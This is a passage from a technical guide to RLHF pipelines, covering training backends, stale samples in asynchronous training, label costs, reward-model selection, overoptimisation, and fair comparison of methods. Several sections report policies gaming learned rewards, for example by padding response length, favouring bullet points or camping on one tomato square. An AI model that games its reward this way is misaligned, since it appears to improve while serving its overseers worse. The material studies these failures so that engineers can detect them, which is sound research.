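AlignTune, a toolkit by Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026), lets the user choose between two training backends, TRL and Unsloth, in one configuration. Unsloth speeds up training by modifying the Transformers library for every program in the same session. A run that is supposed to use TRL alone can therefore behave differently depending on which library loads first. AlignTune blocks these modifications when the user selects TRL, and otherwise loads Unsloth only when needed. Before PPO training, it also checks that the policy and the reward model belong to compatible model families.

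With the same GRPO configuration on school maths problems, Unsloth trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model 1.28 times as fast as TRL and reached comparable accuracy. Lyngkhoi and colleagues conclude that users can choose a backend based on speed alone. They tested one model and dataset for GRPO and another for DPO, so it's worth repeating the comparison before relying on their conclusion elsewhere.

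Measured differences between frameworks can be larger. Hu and colleagues compared OpenRLHF with three others:

| Test | OpenRLHF | Other framework |
|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, responses up to 8,000 tokens, time per step | 328.6 s | 511.1 s (verl) |
| 7-billion-parameter model, responses up to 8,000 tokens, time per step | 226.4 s | 232.4 s (verl) |
| GRPO on school maths, one epoch | 1,657 s | 5,189 s (TRL) |
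| PPO on 1,024 prompts, one epoch | 236.8 s | 855.1 s (DeepSpeed-Chat) |

The first two tests ran on eight H200 GPUs. Hu and colleagues report average speedups over verl of 1.22, 1.42 and 1.68 times for models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They describe these as geometric means, but their published step times give 1.15, 1.18 and 1.39. OpenRLHF's own developers ran all the tests, and only the last is ordinary RLHF. The speedup over verl depends heavily on the workload, as the two 8,000-token results show. A short trial with the intended model and response length is a better guide than a published average.

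### Stale samples

In a synchronous pipeline, training waits for the longest response in the batch to finish. An asynchronous pipeline keeps generating while the policy trains, so GPUs sit idle less, but the policy learns from responses that an older version of it generated.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compares the speed and accuracy of synchronous and asynchronous training on maths problems. On six GPUs, a synchronous step took 97.0 seconds and an asynchronous step took 26.2. In the main experiment, which used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and a different arrangement of GPUs, the best average accuracy within 300 steps was 41.1% for synchronous training and 36.3% for asynchronous. The gap was wider, 45.1% against 29.2%, when a smaller model used tools over several turns.

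They split the delay into two parts. If the trainer has reached version c when a response is finished, and uses the response at version j, the average lag is

$$\text{lag} = (c - \bar v) + (j - c)$$

where v̄ is the average version that wrote its tokens. Suppose version 10 wrote half of a response and version 12 wrote the other half, the trainer was at version 12 when the response was finished, and training used it at version 15. The generation lag is 1 and the waiting lag is 3. An engineer can reduce the waiting lag without slowing generation, by discarding responses when more are queued than the trainer can use.

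Discarding the oldest responses first would leave the policy training mostly on easy problems, because hard problems tend to need long responses, which take longer to generate. Li and colleagues instead discount a response's generation lag when the current policy still gives its tokens similar probabilities. Their method reached 41.3% in the main experiment, versus 39.2% when they ranked responses by raw age. It added only about two seconds per step and matched the accuracy of synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time.

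*Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes another remedy, a weighting rule for GRPO that limits the bias from stale responses. OpenRLHF includes corrections that mask or clip tokens whose probability has changed too much. By default, it keeps at most one batch waiting. In its most aggressive mode, it swaps in new weights while responses are still being generated, so a single response can contain tokens from both the old and new policies.

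Both papers tested reasoning tasks, and Li and colleagues computed rewards by checking answers, so those rewards never go out of date. In a preference pipeline the reward model changes too, so a response waiting to be used for training can have an outdated score as well as outdated text. Scoring each response just before training would fix the score, much as PEBBLE relabels its stored experience. This takes one pass of the reward model, which is far less computation than generating the response again.

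### When people supply the answers

The 2017 contractors answered a query in 3 to 5 seconds. Comparing long texts takes longer. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a team of fewer than 20 trained annotators spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair and produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week over about nine months. At 2,500 a week, 200,000 comparisons would take 80 weeks. An online method that updates after every 64 comparisons would update about once an hour, and only while the annotators were working.

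The engineer has to choose what the GPUs do in the meantime. If the policy keeps training against a reward model that isn't learning anything new, it risks overoptimising. One safeguard is to limit the number of policy updates per comparison received, so that training pauses when comparisons stop arriving. Weekly rounds like Anthropic's suit human working patterns better than continuous updates.

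Uneven labelling also affects the data. Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to follow the decaying schedule, but people gave feedback at irregular rates, and one contractor's departure from the schedule made progress on the Hopper robot erratic. On most Atari games, a set of human answers often did about as well as a simulated set 40% smaller. Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible causes: mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and bursts of labelling that concentrated the comparisons on a narrow range of behaviour. Spreading the labelling evenly over training addresses the last cause. Keeping the queue of unanswered pairs short also helps, because the selection rule chose those pairs for an earlier version of the reward model, and the current one may already have learned the answers.

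### When active selection pays for itself

In 2017, an Atari run cost $25 for computing, which was about a day on a machine with one GPU, and $36 for about five hours of labeling. Christiano and colleagues concluded that further label savings were already bringing diminishing returns. Even free labels would have cut the total only from $61 to $25.

Language models changed both sides of this balance. Melikidze and colleagues generated 30 responses for each of 60,000 prompts, 1.8 million in all, to choose 60,000 pairs. Choosing pairs at random would have needed only 120,000. Whether the extra generation is worthwhile depends on the price of a label.

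Let p be the full cost of a randomly chosen pair, including writing its two responses and labelling them. Let e be the extra cost of choosing a pair actively. If random choice needs s times as many pairs as active selection to reach the same quality, then N active pairs cost N(p + e) and the equivalent random pairs cost sNp. Active selection is cheaper when

$$s > 1 + \frac{e}{p}$$

Melikidze and colleagues estimate that writing the responses takes 600 GPU hours, or 1.2 GPU seconds per response. Active selection needs 28 more responses per prompt and about 2 seconds for the selection loop, which adds about 36 GPU seconds per prompt. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, e is about $0.03.

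| Source of labels | Cost of a random pair (p) | Label saving needed (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Melikidze and colleagues' own judge | $0.004 | 8.4 times |
| Machine labels, *Human or Synthetic?* | $0.010 to $0.019 | 3.9 to 2.5 times |
| Human labels, *Skywork-Reward-V2* | $0.10 to $0.70 | 1.3 to 1.04 times |
| Human labels, *Human or Synthetic?* | $1.30 to $1.55 | 1.02 times |

The prices in the second and fourth rows come from *Human or Synthetic?* (2026). The machine price includes generating the responses with an 8-billion-parameter model and judging them with a 32-billion-parameter one. The human price covers only the annotators' work, but it is more than a dollar a label, so adding the cost of generating two responses would barely change it.

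Melikidze and colleagues found a sixfold saving with DPO, which would cover the cost of selection at every price in the table except that of their own judge. For reward models the saving was about 1.5 times, which is enough only with human labels. *Random Is Hard to Beat* found that selection didn't improve on random choice with online DPO, and in that case it never pays for itself.

The extra cost e is easier to reduce than the label price. Using ten candidate responses instead of 30, at the same cost per response, lowers the saving needed with the cheap judge from 8.4 times to 3.4 times. For online methods that already generate many responses per prompt, e is close to zero.

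Active selection also has a fixed setup cost F, for training an uncertainty model and tuning the selection rule. This adds F/(Np) to the right-hand side of the condition. If setup costs $5,000 and the project needs 10,000 actively chosen pairs at $1.30 each, the saving has to be at least 1.4 times instead of 1.02 times. A small project may therefore do better with random pairs even when people supply the labels.

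When a model's labels are cheap enough, labelling a whole pool can cost less than paying people to label a selected part of it. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments in the pool for $28, plus $6 for an initial filter. Paying people to label 530 actively chosen comments cost $44. These were classification labels for existing text, whereas a preference pipeline that writes its own candidates would also have to cover the cost of generating every response in order to label every pair.

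## Replacing one part and checking what else changes

Most pipelines let an engineer swap a part by changing a line or two of configuration. Checking whether the new combination still learns what people want is harder, because developers tune the parts together and some of the dependencies between them are hidden. Replacing only the policy is the mildest test.

### Training a fresh policy on a finished reward model

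A reward model that has captured people's preferences should be able to train a second policy as well as it trained the first. Relearning tests this by freezing the reward model, training a new policy from random weights on its scores, and measuring that policy's performance by the true reward. Reusing a reward model with a better reinforcement learning algorithm or a different network depends on this ability.

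McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that learned rewards often fail to train new policies from scratch. Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for large movements. A simulated teacher compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips, spread evenly over 50 rounds. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the policy trained alongside the reward model, from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each training length, they trained ten reward models, then five new policies on each.

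With more practice, the original policy improved while the fresh policies got worse. The paper shows this decline only in plots, but each average comes from 50 fresh policies, so the trend is unlikely to be due to chance.

The probable cause is the data used to train the reward model. With 8 million steps, the policy trains for 160,000 steps between rounds instead of 20,000. It soon runs well, so most of the later comparisons are between two good runs. The reward model then learns little about the difference between bad and mediocre running, which is the distinction a fresh policy needs first. McKinney and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. In a small 10-by-10 gridworld, the extra training between rounds did not noticeably hurt the fresh policies, even though the learned reward moved further from the true one.

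A second gridworld shows a different cause. It has an inside room and an outside room connected by a narrow gap, and the policy earns reward for staying inside. The original policy stayed inside, so the reward model was trained on few clips from the outside room. Its scores there were almost arbitrary, and some outside squares scored higher than any inside square. With a single reward network, some fresh policies did much better than the original, but almost as many earned almost no reward.

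Averaging five reward networks fixed this, and every fresh policy then did at least as well as its original. If the networks' errors are independent where they have no data, averaging cuts the typical error by a factor of √5 (about 2.2), so a false peak is less likely to exceed the real rewards. The ensemble barely changed the original policy's performance, so testing only that policy would not have revealed the benefit. The fix may not carry over to language-model ensembles that share a pretrained network, because their errors overlap.

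Relearning went better in a later study. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a flawed reward that a person has written and use comparisons to learn a correction g:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. Each round compares the current policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy. When the written reward ranks a pair of trajectories wrongly, the loss favours lowering the worse trajectory's score over raising the better one's.

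They then trained new policies on the repaired rewards in simulators of motorway traffic, pandemic lockdowns and insulin dosing. These were near-optimal in all three. When the researchers trained for more steps than they had used during the repair, performance held in the traffic simulator and improved in the pandemic one, but the insulin policy eventually got worse with substantially more steps. They recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair.

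Two features of the method probably helped. The written reward already carried some information about the whole range of behaviour, including bad behaviour. When the researchers replaced it with a random network in a gridworld, the method no longer reached near-optimal performance. The method also trains a new policy after every correction, so the next round of comparisons can reveal errors that only a fresh policy would run into.

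Both studies used simulated teachers, and in the HalfCheetah and repair experiments the fresh policy was trained with the same algorithm as the original. Using a different algorithm would be a harder test.

### Choosing a reward model by its benchmark score

Engineers who work with language models rarely train a reward model from scratch for every project. They can download one, and the obvious way to choose is by benchmark score. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, which Melikidze and colleagues used to test their reward models. For most of its prompts, the reward model has to score the correct response above three wrong ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

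A reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts its performance in best-of-N sampling well. Malik and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model write 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, then had each of 113 reward models pick one. The correlation between the reward models' scores and the quality of their picks was 0.87. The researchers chose a fairly weak model to write the responses because stronger models' responses were too often correct for the choice to matter much.

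PPO gave a very different result. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models and averaged the scores over nine tasks. The starting model scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO scored 60.3. Each reward model in the table started from either a Tulu model or Llama 3.1 Instruct. "Familiar" prompts are PPO prompts from the same source as the reward model's training data.

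| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 from Tulu, familiar prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| 3 from Tulu, deliberately poor | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| 2 from Tulu, unfamiliar prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| 3 from Llama Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The benchmark identifies the bad reward models. Among the nine in the first row, though, a 19-point gap on the benchmark made almost no difference after PPO. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was also the best at picking from 16 responses, yet PPO with it raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. PPO with a reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark brought the policy to 60.2.

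Tulu and Llama Instruct use the same Llama 3.1 base model and tokeniser, and differ only in their later training. AlignTune's check that the policy and the reward model come from compatible families would presumably accept this combination.

Tuning could explain part of the gap. Malik and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.05 and repeated the runs with 0.0325, which did not close it. But the scales of reward models' scores can differ by more than these two coefficients do, and a reward model with unusually large scores would need a higher coefficient, not a lower one. Another possible cause is that reward models tend to give slightly higher scores to text from the model they started from, so one built on Llama Instruct might push a Tulu policy towards Llama's style, whether or not that helps.

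Malik and colleagues advise engineers to train their own reward model instead of downloading a high-scoring one. They recommend starting from the policy's own supervised model, using the high-scoring model's training data and settings, and including comparisons on the kind of prompts that the policy will train on.

### Two judges with the same accuracy

The same problem affects judges that write out their reasoning. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. Qwen3-14B scored 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2%, and RRM-32B scored 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1%.

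Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy with PPO. The policy earned +1 if the judge preferred its response to a fixed reference response, and −1 otherwise. The predicted reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy's average over eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 59.1. With RRM-32B, the policy's quality collapsed during training. Lai and colleagues plot this collapse without giving the average, but their published correlations imply that it was about 54.8.

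They attribute this to RRM-32B more often picking the right response for the wrong reason, such as its bullet points. They had Gemini 3 Pro check each correct decision against a reference explanation. It found faulty reasoning in 59%, 37% and 62% of RRM-32B's correct decisions on the three benchmarks, compared with 40%, 20% and 37% of Qwen3-14B's. A policy can easily add bullet points without improving its advice, so it can easily exploit a judge that rewards them.

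Lai and colleagues propose scoring judges by how often they get both the decision and the reasoning right. Across benchmarks, this score's correlation with the quality of the trained policy was 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for plain accuracy. These figures match a calculation over only seven judges, including RRM-32B. Without RRM-32B, the published scores of the other six give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for the new score and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Checking the reasoning still looks useful, but most of its apparent advantage comes from the failed RRM-32B run.

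Training experiments give more direct evidence. Lai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to get more decisions right, and its accuracy on their version of RewardBench 2 rose from 82.7% to 89.2%. But the policy trained with this judge scored 57.6, slightly below the 58.1 for the policy trained with the original judge. Training the judge on both decisions and reasoning gave similar accuracy, 89.8%, but a higher policy score, 59.7.

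### Small and large reward models

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They scored 92.0, 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2 on the original RewardBench, so the largest gained only 3.2 points over the smallest for about ten times the computation. Nvidia then used each reward model to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy.

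The largest reward model, with 72B parameters, gave the best policy on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, after scores were corrected for style. With the 7B reward model, the policy raised its reward mainly by writing longer responses, and its ArenaHard score dropped considerably after the correction. Response length stayed much more stable with the 72B model. The 72B model's policy also scored about three points higher than the 7B model's policy on AIME 2025, a maths competition, although neither reward model was intended to improve maths.

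Changing the reward model also changed which optimiser settings worked. With the 7B model, training collapsed early, and the team added two fixes on top of a small KL penalty:

- Averaging the loss within each response before averaging over the batch. When the loss averages over all tokens directly, a 1,000-token response counts ten times as much as a 100-token one.
- Reward shaping, which normalises the rewards for each prompt and passes them through a tanh function. A response one standard deviation above average then gets 0.76 and one three standard deviations above gets 0.995, so an outlier can't dominate the update.

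| Settings with the 7B reward model | Best step before collapse | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty only | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| With the loss averaged per response | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| With reward shaping as well | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

Reward shaping let training run much longer and raised the ordinary score, but the style-corrected score fell slightly. The extra steps may have improved the policy's style more than its substance.

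With the 72B reward model and a different 8B policy, the same team got slightly better results without the KL penalty or either fix. The ArenaHard score rose from 90.0 to 91.0 and the AIME 2025 score from 73.8 to 75.0. Keeping these safeguards after upgrading the reward model may therefore reduce performance a little, but if an engineer downgrades the reward model without adding them, the whole run may fail.

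Wang and colleagues also confirm that training often became unstable or collapsed on prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, so they used only prompts from that data. They left out maths prompts as well, because including them had lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%.

### Overoptimisation

Many of these failures are examples of overoptimisation, with the predicted reward still rising after the policy's true quality has started to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its answers, and tracked both scores as the policy moved away from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed the curve

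$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_o \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})}$$

where α describes how useful the reward model is at first and β_o how quickly its errors take over. (The β_o here has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.) The true score peaks when log d equals α/β_o − 1.

In an invented example, reward model A has α = 1.0 and β_o = 0.4, and reward model B has α = 0.8 and β_o = 0.25.

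| KL from the starting policy (nats) | True gain with model A | True gain with model B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.45 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 1.78 | 1.81 |
| 64 | 1.35 | 2.24 |

Model A is better for a policy that stays close to its starting point, while model B is better for one that moves far away. Replacing the optimiser with a stronger one can therefore make the better-scoring reward model the worse choice, even though neither model has changed. A longer run, a lower KL coefficient or a more capable policy can have the same effect.

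This also helps explain why RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-N so much better than PPO. Choosing the best of N responses can move the distribution of responses by at most

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

nats, which is about 1.8 for 16 responses. PPO has no such limit, so the policy can reach responses that the original model would almost never write.

A gridworld from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues shows how a reasonable-looking reward fails under strong optimisation. The policy has to water all the tomatoes, and the true reward gives points only for the first visit to each. In every comparison, the trajectory that visited more tomatoes was preferred. After 1,800 comparisons, a reward model trained from scratch gave points whenever the policy was on a tomato square. A policy that wanders around the grid would earn more of this reward by finding more tomatoes, but the trained policy found one tomato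 and stayed there.

In the small gridworlds, McKinney and colleagues calculated a near-optimal policy for the learned reward directly, instead of training the fresh policy by trial and error. This is about as strong as optimisation can get, so any large enough false peak in the learned reward would attract the policy, including peaks the original policy had never reached.

### A procedure for swapping a part

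Researchers should change one part at a time, and should keep the old pipeline running and record its curves and final score for comparison.

To check the interface, a team can score a few hundred responses with known preferences through the full pipeline, using the real template and tokeniser. Accuracy should match the figure from reward model training. Small settings can make a large difference. Wang and colleagues' reward model built on Qwen3-14B scored 91.7 on RewardBench in the model's non-thinking mode but 46.4, worse than guessing, in its thinking mode.

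**3. Retune the settings that depend on the part.**

| New part | What to retune or redo |
|---|---|
| Reward model | KL coefficient, reward normalisation and loss averaging. Check that its training prompts match the policy's |
| Policy optimiser | KL coefficient, learning rate and number of steps. Collect comparisons of the new policy's behaviour |
| Query selection rule | The uncertainty estimate it needs. Repeat the test with the optimiser in use, since DeltaQwen beat random choice only with DPO |
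| Source of feedback | The assumed error rate and the reward scale. Repeat the tests for length and style bias |
| Policy only | Number of steps. Add comparisons of poor and half-trained behaviour |

For a new reward model, the KL coefficient can start in proportion to the spread of scores within a prompt:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta_{\text{old}} \times \frac{\text{spread}_{\text{new}}}{\text{spread}_{\text{old}}}$$

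If the spread rises from 1.0 to 2.5, a coefficient of 0.05 becomes 0.125. GRPO doesn't need this adjustment.

The engineer should start with a short run and log four curves. The first is the predicted reward before any normalisation, because rewards normalised within each prompt always average zero. If the reward model is retrained during the run, its zero point can shift, so the engineer should also score a fixed set of responses each time it is retrained. The second curve is the KL divergence from the starting policy, which is worth logging even when the KL coefficient is zero. The third is response length, and the fourth is an evaluation that uses neither the reward model nor the judge that labelled its training data.

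| What is happening | Predicted reward | KL | Response length | Independent evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy training | rises, then levels off | rises slowly | fairly steady | rises |
| KL coefficient too high for the reward's scale | almost flat | stays near zero | steady | almost flat |
| KL coefficient too low | jumps early | climbs fast | often unstable | rises briefly, then falls |
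| Policy exploits length | keeps rising | rises | keeps growing | improves only without a length correction |
| Policy exploits something else | keeps rising | keeps rising | can look normal | rises, then falls |
| Reward model doesn't suit the policy | rises | rises | can look normal | barely moves |

The predicted reward can't distinguish most of these failures from success. Checking response length isn't enough either, and penalising length removes it as a warning sign. In *R-Align*, a response lost its reward if it was more than 40% to 60% longer than the reference, but the policy trained with RRM-32B still collapsed.

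The independent evaluation can be small, because it only has to detect a large drop. A win rate from 200 comparisons has a margin of error of about seven points. But the evaluation should cover abilities that the reward model doesn't measure. RLHF with Wang and colleagues' 72B reward model raised one 8B policy's ArenaHard score by 20.1 points but lowered the policy's score on IFEval, which tests whether responses follow precise instructions, by 20.7. The team had to recover the lost ability in a later training stage.

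In simulated robotics and games, the policy starts from random weights, which are not a useful reference, so KL from the starting policy is not very informative. Disagreement within a reward ensemble on the policy's latest clips is a reasonable substitute, since it tends to rise as the policy reaches behaviour that nobody has compared. Episode length replaces response length. In a relearning failure, unlike the failures in the table, the fresh policy's true reward can stay low from the beginning while its predicted reward climbs.

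**5. Choose the checkpoint by the independent evaluation.** The checkpoint with the highest predicted reward is often past the peak.

**6. A longer run with the chosen settings can show whether quality falls after the planned stopping point.** Twice the usual number of steps is a reasonable test. The insulin reward looked sound until the policy trained well past the number of steps used in the repair. If quality falls soon after the planned stopping point, a later change that makes the optimiser faster could cause the same drop within the planned number of steps.

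If a new part does worse than the one it replaced, running the old part with the new settings can help show why. If the old part now does worse than it did before, the settings are probably at fault. If it does as well as before, the new part may need different settings or may not suit the rest of the pipeline. If the new part is a reward model, the next step is to retrain it starting from the policy's own supervised model before giving up on its recipe.

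## Comparing methods fairly

A part that passes the checks above works in its new pipeline. Showing that it is better than the part it replaced is harder, because the result of the comparison can depend on the other parts of the pipeline.

### Fixed settings or tuned pipelines

Suppose an engineer tries two reward models with two optimisers and measures each policy's win rate against the same starting model. In this invented example, the win rates in percent are:

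| | Optimiser A | Optimiser B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Reward model 2 | 52 | 58 | 55 |

Testing only with optimiser A would lead someone to conclude that reward model 1 is better by eight points, while testing only with optimiser B would favour reward model 2 by the same margin. The two models' averages are equal, so which one is better depends on the optimiser.

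Most papers don't run the whole grid. One common design swaps only the part under test and keeps every other part and setting fixed, so any difference beyond noise must come from the swap. But the fixed parts may suit one candidate better than the other. If optimiser A is the default because its developers built it alongside reward model 1, the eight-point lead is partly due to the two having been developed together.

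The other common design tunes each whole pipeline and compares the best versions, which here means 60 against 58. Neither candidate is tested with unsuitable settings, and the result is what someone needs when choosing a complete pipeline. But it can't show whether the gap came from the reward model, the optimiser or how well the two work together. The B-Pref comparison of PEBBLE with PrefPPO has this weakness.

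Running the full grid answers both questions and also measures the interaction. Switching from A to B lowers the win rate by ten points with reward model 1 and raises it by six with reward model 2, a difference of 16. If the parts were interchangeable, the difference would be zero. Measuring the interaction takes a lot of data because it combines four noisy win rates. With 200 comparisons per win rate, the margin of error is about seven points for each one and about 14 for the interaction. With 1,000 comparisons, the margins fall to about three and six.

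Full grids also grow quickly. Three options each for the reward model, the selection rule and the optimiser make 27 pipelines, or 270 runs at ten runs each. A compromise that needs fewer runs is to test the new part in two very different pipelines and retune only the settings that depend on it, such as the KL coefficient.

Rankings do reverse in real experiments. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) tested two reward models, a per-step network and a transformer similar to the one in *Preference Transformer*, with three optimisers and two sources of labels. The optimisers, IQL, CQL and TD3BC, all learn a policy from a fixed dataset. The labels came from a simulated teacher or from a team of about 100 crowd workers. The table gives average scores on nine locomotion datasets, where 100 is expert level and each score averages three runs.

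| Optimiser | Simulated labels, per-step network | Simulated labels, transformer | Crowd labels, per-step network | Crowd labels, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 73.7 | 69.9 | 73.3 | 69.1 |
| CQL | 50.9 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | 74.8 | 63.3 | 51.9 | 71.8 |

With TD3BC, the per-step network leads by 11 points on simulated labels but trails by 20 on crowd labels. A study that used only simulated labels would have recommended the per-step network.

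With crowd labels, the ranking of the two reward models also seems to change with the optimiser, since the per-step network leads by four points on average with IQL. That lead comes entirely from one hopping-robot dataset, where the per-step network scored 87.1 and the transformer 22.7. On the other eight datasets, the transformer leads by 74.9 to 71.6 on average. With only three runs per score, one bad result can decide a ranking, so the scores for each task are worth reading as well as the average.

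### What a shared PEBBLE backbone gains and hides

Many robotics papers build on PEBBLE with disagreement sampling and change one part of the pipeline, keeping the rest fixed. *PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this to test a new source of labels. Ten copies of GPT-4o each wrote a function for scoring clips of robot behaviour, and the method combined their scores into one preference. The paper compared this method with a simulated teacher and a method based on a single language model, running all three through PEBBLE with the same hyperparameters and selection rule. Each task had a set number of queries, from 600 for walking to 5,000 for opening a drawer. Over five runs per task, the new labels did about as well as the simulated teacher's on most tasks and better on two.

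Because the three pipelines differ only in their labels, any real difference in their results must come from the labels. With a shared backbone, each team also doesn't have to build and tune its own system, and results from different papers are easier to compare.

However, the shared defaults affect which new parts look useful. PEBBLE's exploration phase already produces varied clips, so a method that helps when clips are monotonous may show no benefit. Disagreement sampling could make a label source look worse than it would under random selection if the source is reliable on obvious pairs but poor on close ones. Wang, Zhao and colleagues sensibly ran an ablation on the backbone algorithm.

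Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, used both designs. Their method, R4, learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" instead of comparisons. To test its loss function, they trained R4 and an older rating method on the same fixed set of rated clips, using the same procedure. R4 led to faster learning or higher final returns on all three tasks.

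They then compared complete systems that collect feedback during training, letting each rival keep its own schedule and selection rule. Giving the rivals R4's schedule, which collects more feedback early, made them worse, so the published comparison uses each rival's strongest configuration. Finally, they removed R4's schedule and selection rule, and R4 did about as well without them on two of three tasks. This supports the view that the loss function produces most of the gain.

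### Equal budgets and equal tuning

Two methods with the same label budget can require different amounts of human work. Kharyal and colleagues count either a rating or a comparison as one label, but a person has to watch two clips to compare them, so the comparison methods use twice as much viewing time at equal budgets. A rating can also carry more information, up to two bits on a four-point scale, while a choice between two clips carries at most one. When people supply the labels, minutes of their time are a better measure of the budget than the number of labels.

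Comparing methods at a single label budget can also mislead. For example, one method might reach a 60% win rate after 2,000 labels and then stop improving, while another needs 10,000 labels to reach 60% but goes on to 70%. The better choice depends on how many labels a team can collect. Asghari and colleagues plot the whole curve on a logarithmic axis, because a linear one compresses the early part of the curve and makes different growth rates hard to distinguish.

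When a system collects labels throughout training, its learning curve probably underestimates how well the method would do with a smaller label budget. Halfway through a run with 2,000 labels, the system has collected 1,000 labels, but the policy has had only half the training it would get in a full-length run with a budget of 1,000. Running each budget separately avoids the problem but takes more compute. Lee and colleagues do this in B-Pref, which varies the maximum number of queries.

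Tuning also needs a budget, because each extra setting tried gives a method another chance at a lucky score. Unlike ActiveUltraFeedback's active rules, random selection has no settings of its own. The optimiser that trains on its data does, though, and a fair test would tune those settings just as thoroughly. Asghari and colleagues developed all four of their algorithms by trial and error and don't report how many trials each one had. But they chose settings on one set of 1,000 prompts and computed final scores on a different set of 1,000, so settings that happened to suit the first set gain no advantage.

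### Noise

Results on robot tasks vary a lot between runs. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the success rate for opening a door had a standard deviation of 8.4 points over five runs. If two methods both vary that much, the gap between their five-run averages must exceed about 12 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With ten runs each, the threshold falls to about eight points.

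The repeated runs should cover the whole pipeline. Melikidze and colleagues found that the spread in average policy scores was about twice as large when they repeated the selection of pairs as when they repeated only the final DPO training. A noise threshold based on the final stage alone would therefore have been too low.

Comparing a method with many rivals also makes false positives more likely. Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with four rivals on each task, so they divided the usual 0.05 significance threshold by four. If all the methods were equally good, this would limit the chance of a false positive to 5% on each task, but the chance of at least one across the six tasks could still be as high as 26%.

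### Which model to evaluate

In an active pipeline, the same reward model picks the queries and learns from the answers. Measuring its accuracy on those queries would make it look worse than it is, because the selection rule picks pairs that are hard for the model. The test pairs should be a random sample drawn without any selection rule.

Researchers can test a rule for selecting data by training new models on the data it selects, as Melikidze and colleagues do, or by evaluating the whole loop that selected the data, as Asghari and colleagues do. A rule could do well on one test and badly on the other.

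### B-Pref's simulated teachers

B-Pref takes its walking tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and its robot arm tasks from Meta-world, both widely used sets of simulations. The policy receives readings such as joint positions instead of camera images, and the true reward gives a signal at every step. Lee and colleagues chose these simplifications to separate preference learning from problems of vision and exploration.

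The simulated teacher is one short program with five settings. For each pair of clips, it does the following:

1. It discards the query if the true reward of both clips falls below a skip threshold.
2. It answers "equal" if the two totals differ by less than a tie threshold.
3. Otherwise it prefers clip A with probability σ(κ(G_A − G_B)), where κ sets how consistent the teacher is.
4. It reverses the answer with probability ε.

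Here G is a clip's total true reward, with more weight on later steps:

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

where H is the number of steps in the clip. A perfect teacher has infinite κ, γ = 1, ε = 0 and both thresholds at zero. Each of the other five teachers changes one setting.

| Teacher | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | κ = 1 | errors mostly on close pairs |
| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | wrong on 10% of pairs, however obvious |
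| Skipping | skip threshold above zero | no answer when both clips are poor |
| Indifferent | tie threshold above zero | "equal" for similar clips |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip get about 65% of the weight |

Rewards have different scales on different tasks, so Lee and colleagues set the two thresholds relative to the policy's current performance. Each threshold is a tenth of the policy's average reward over the length of a clip. If the policy gets a total reward of 400 in a 1,000-step episode, its average over a 50-step clip is 20, so each threshold is 2. The thresholds rise as the policy improves, as a person's standards might.

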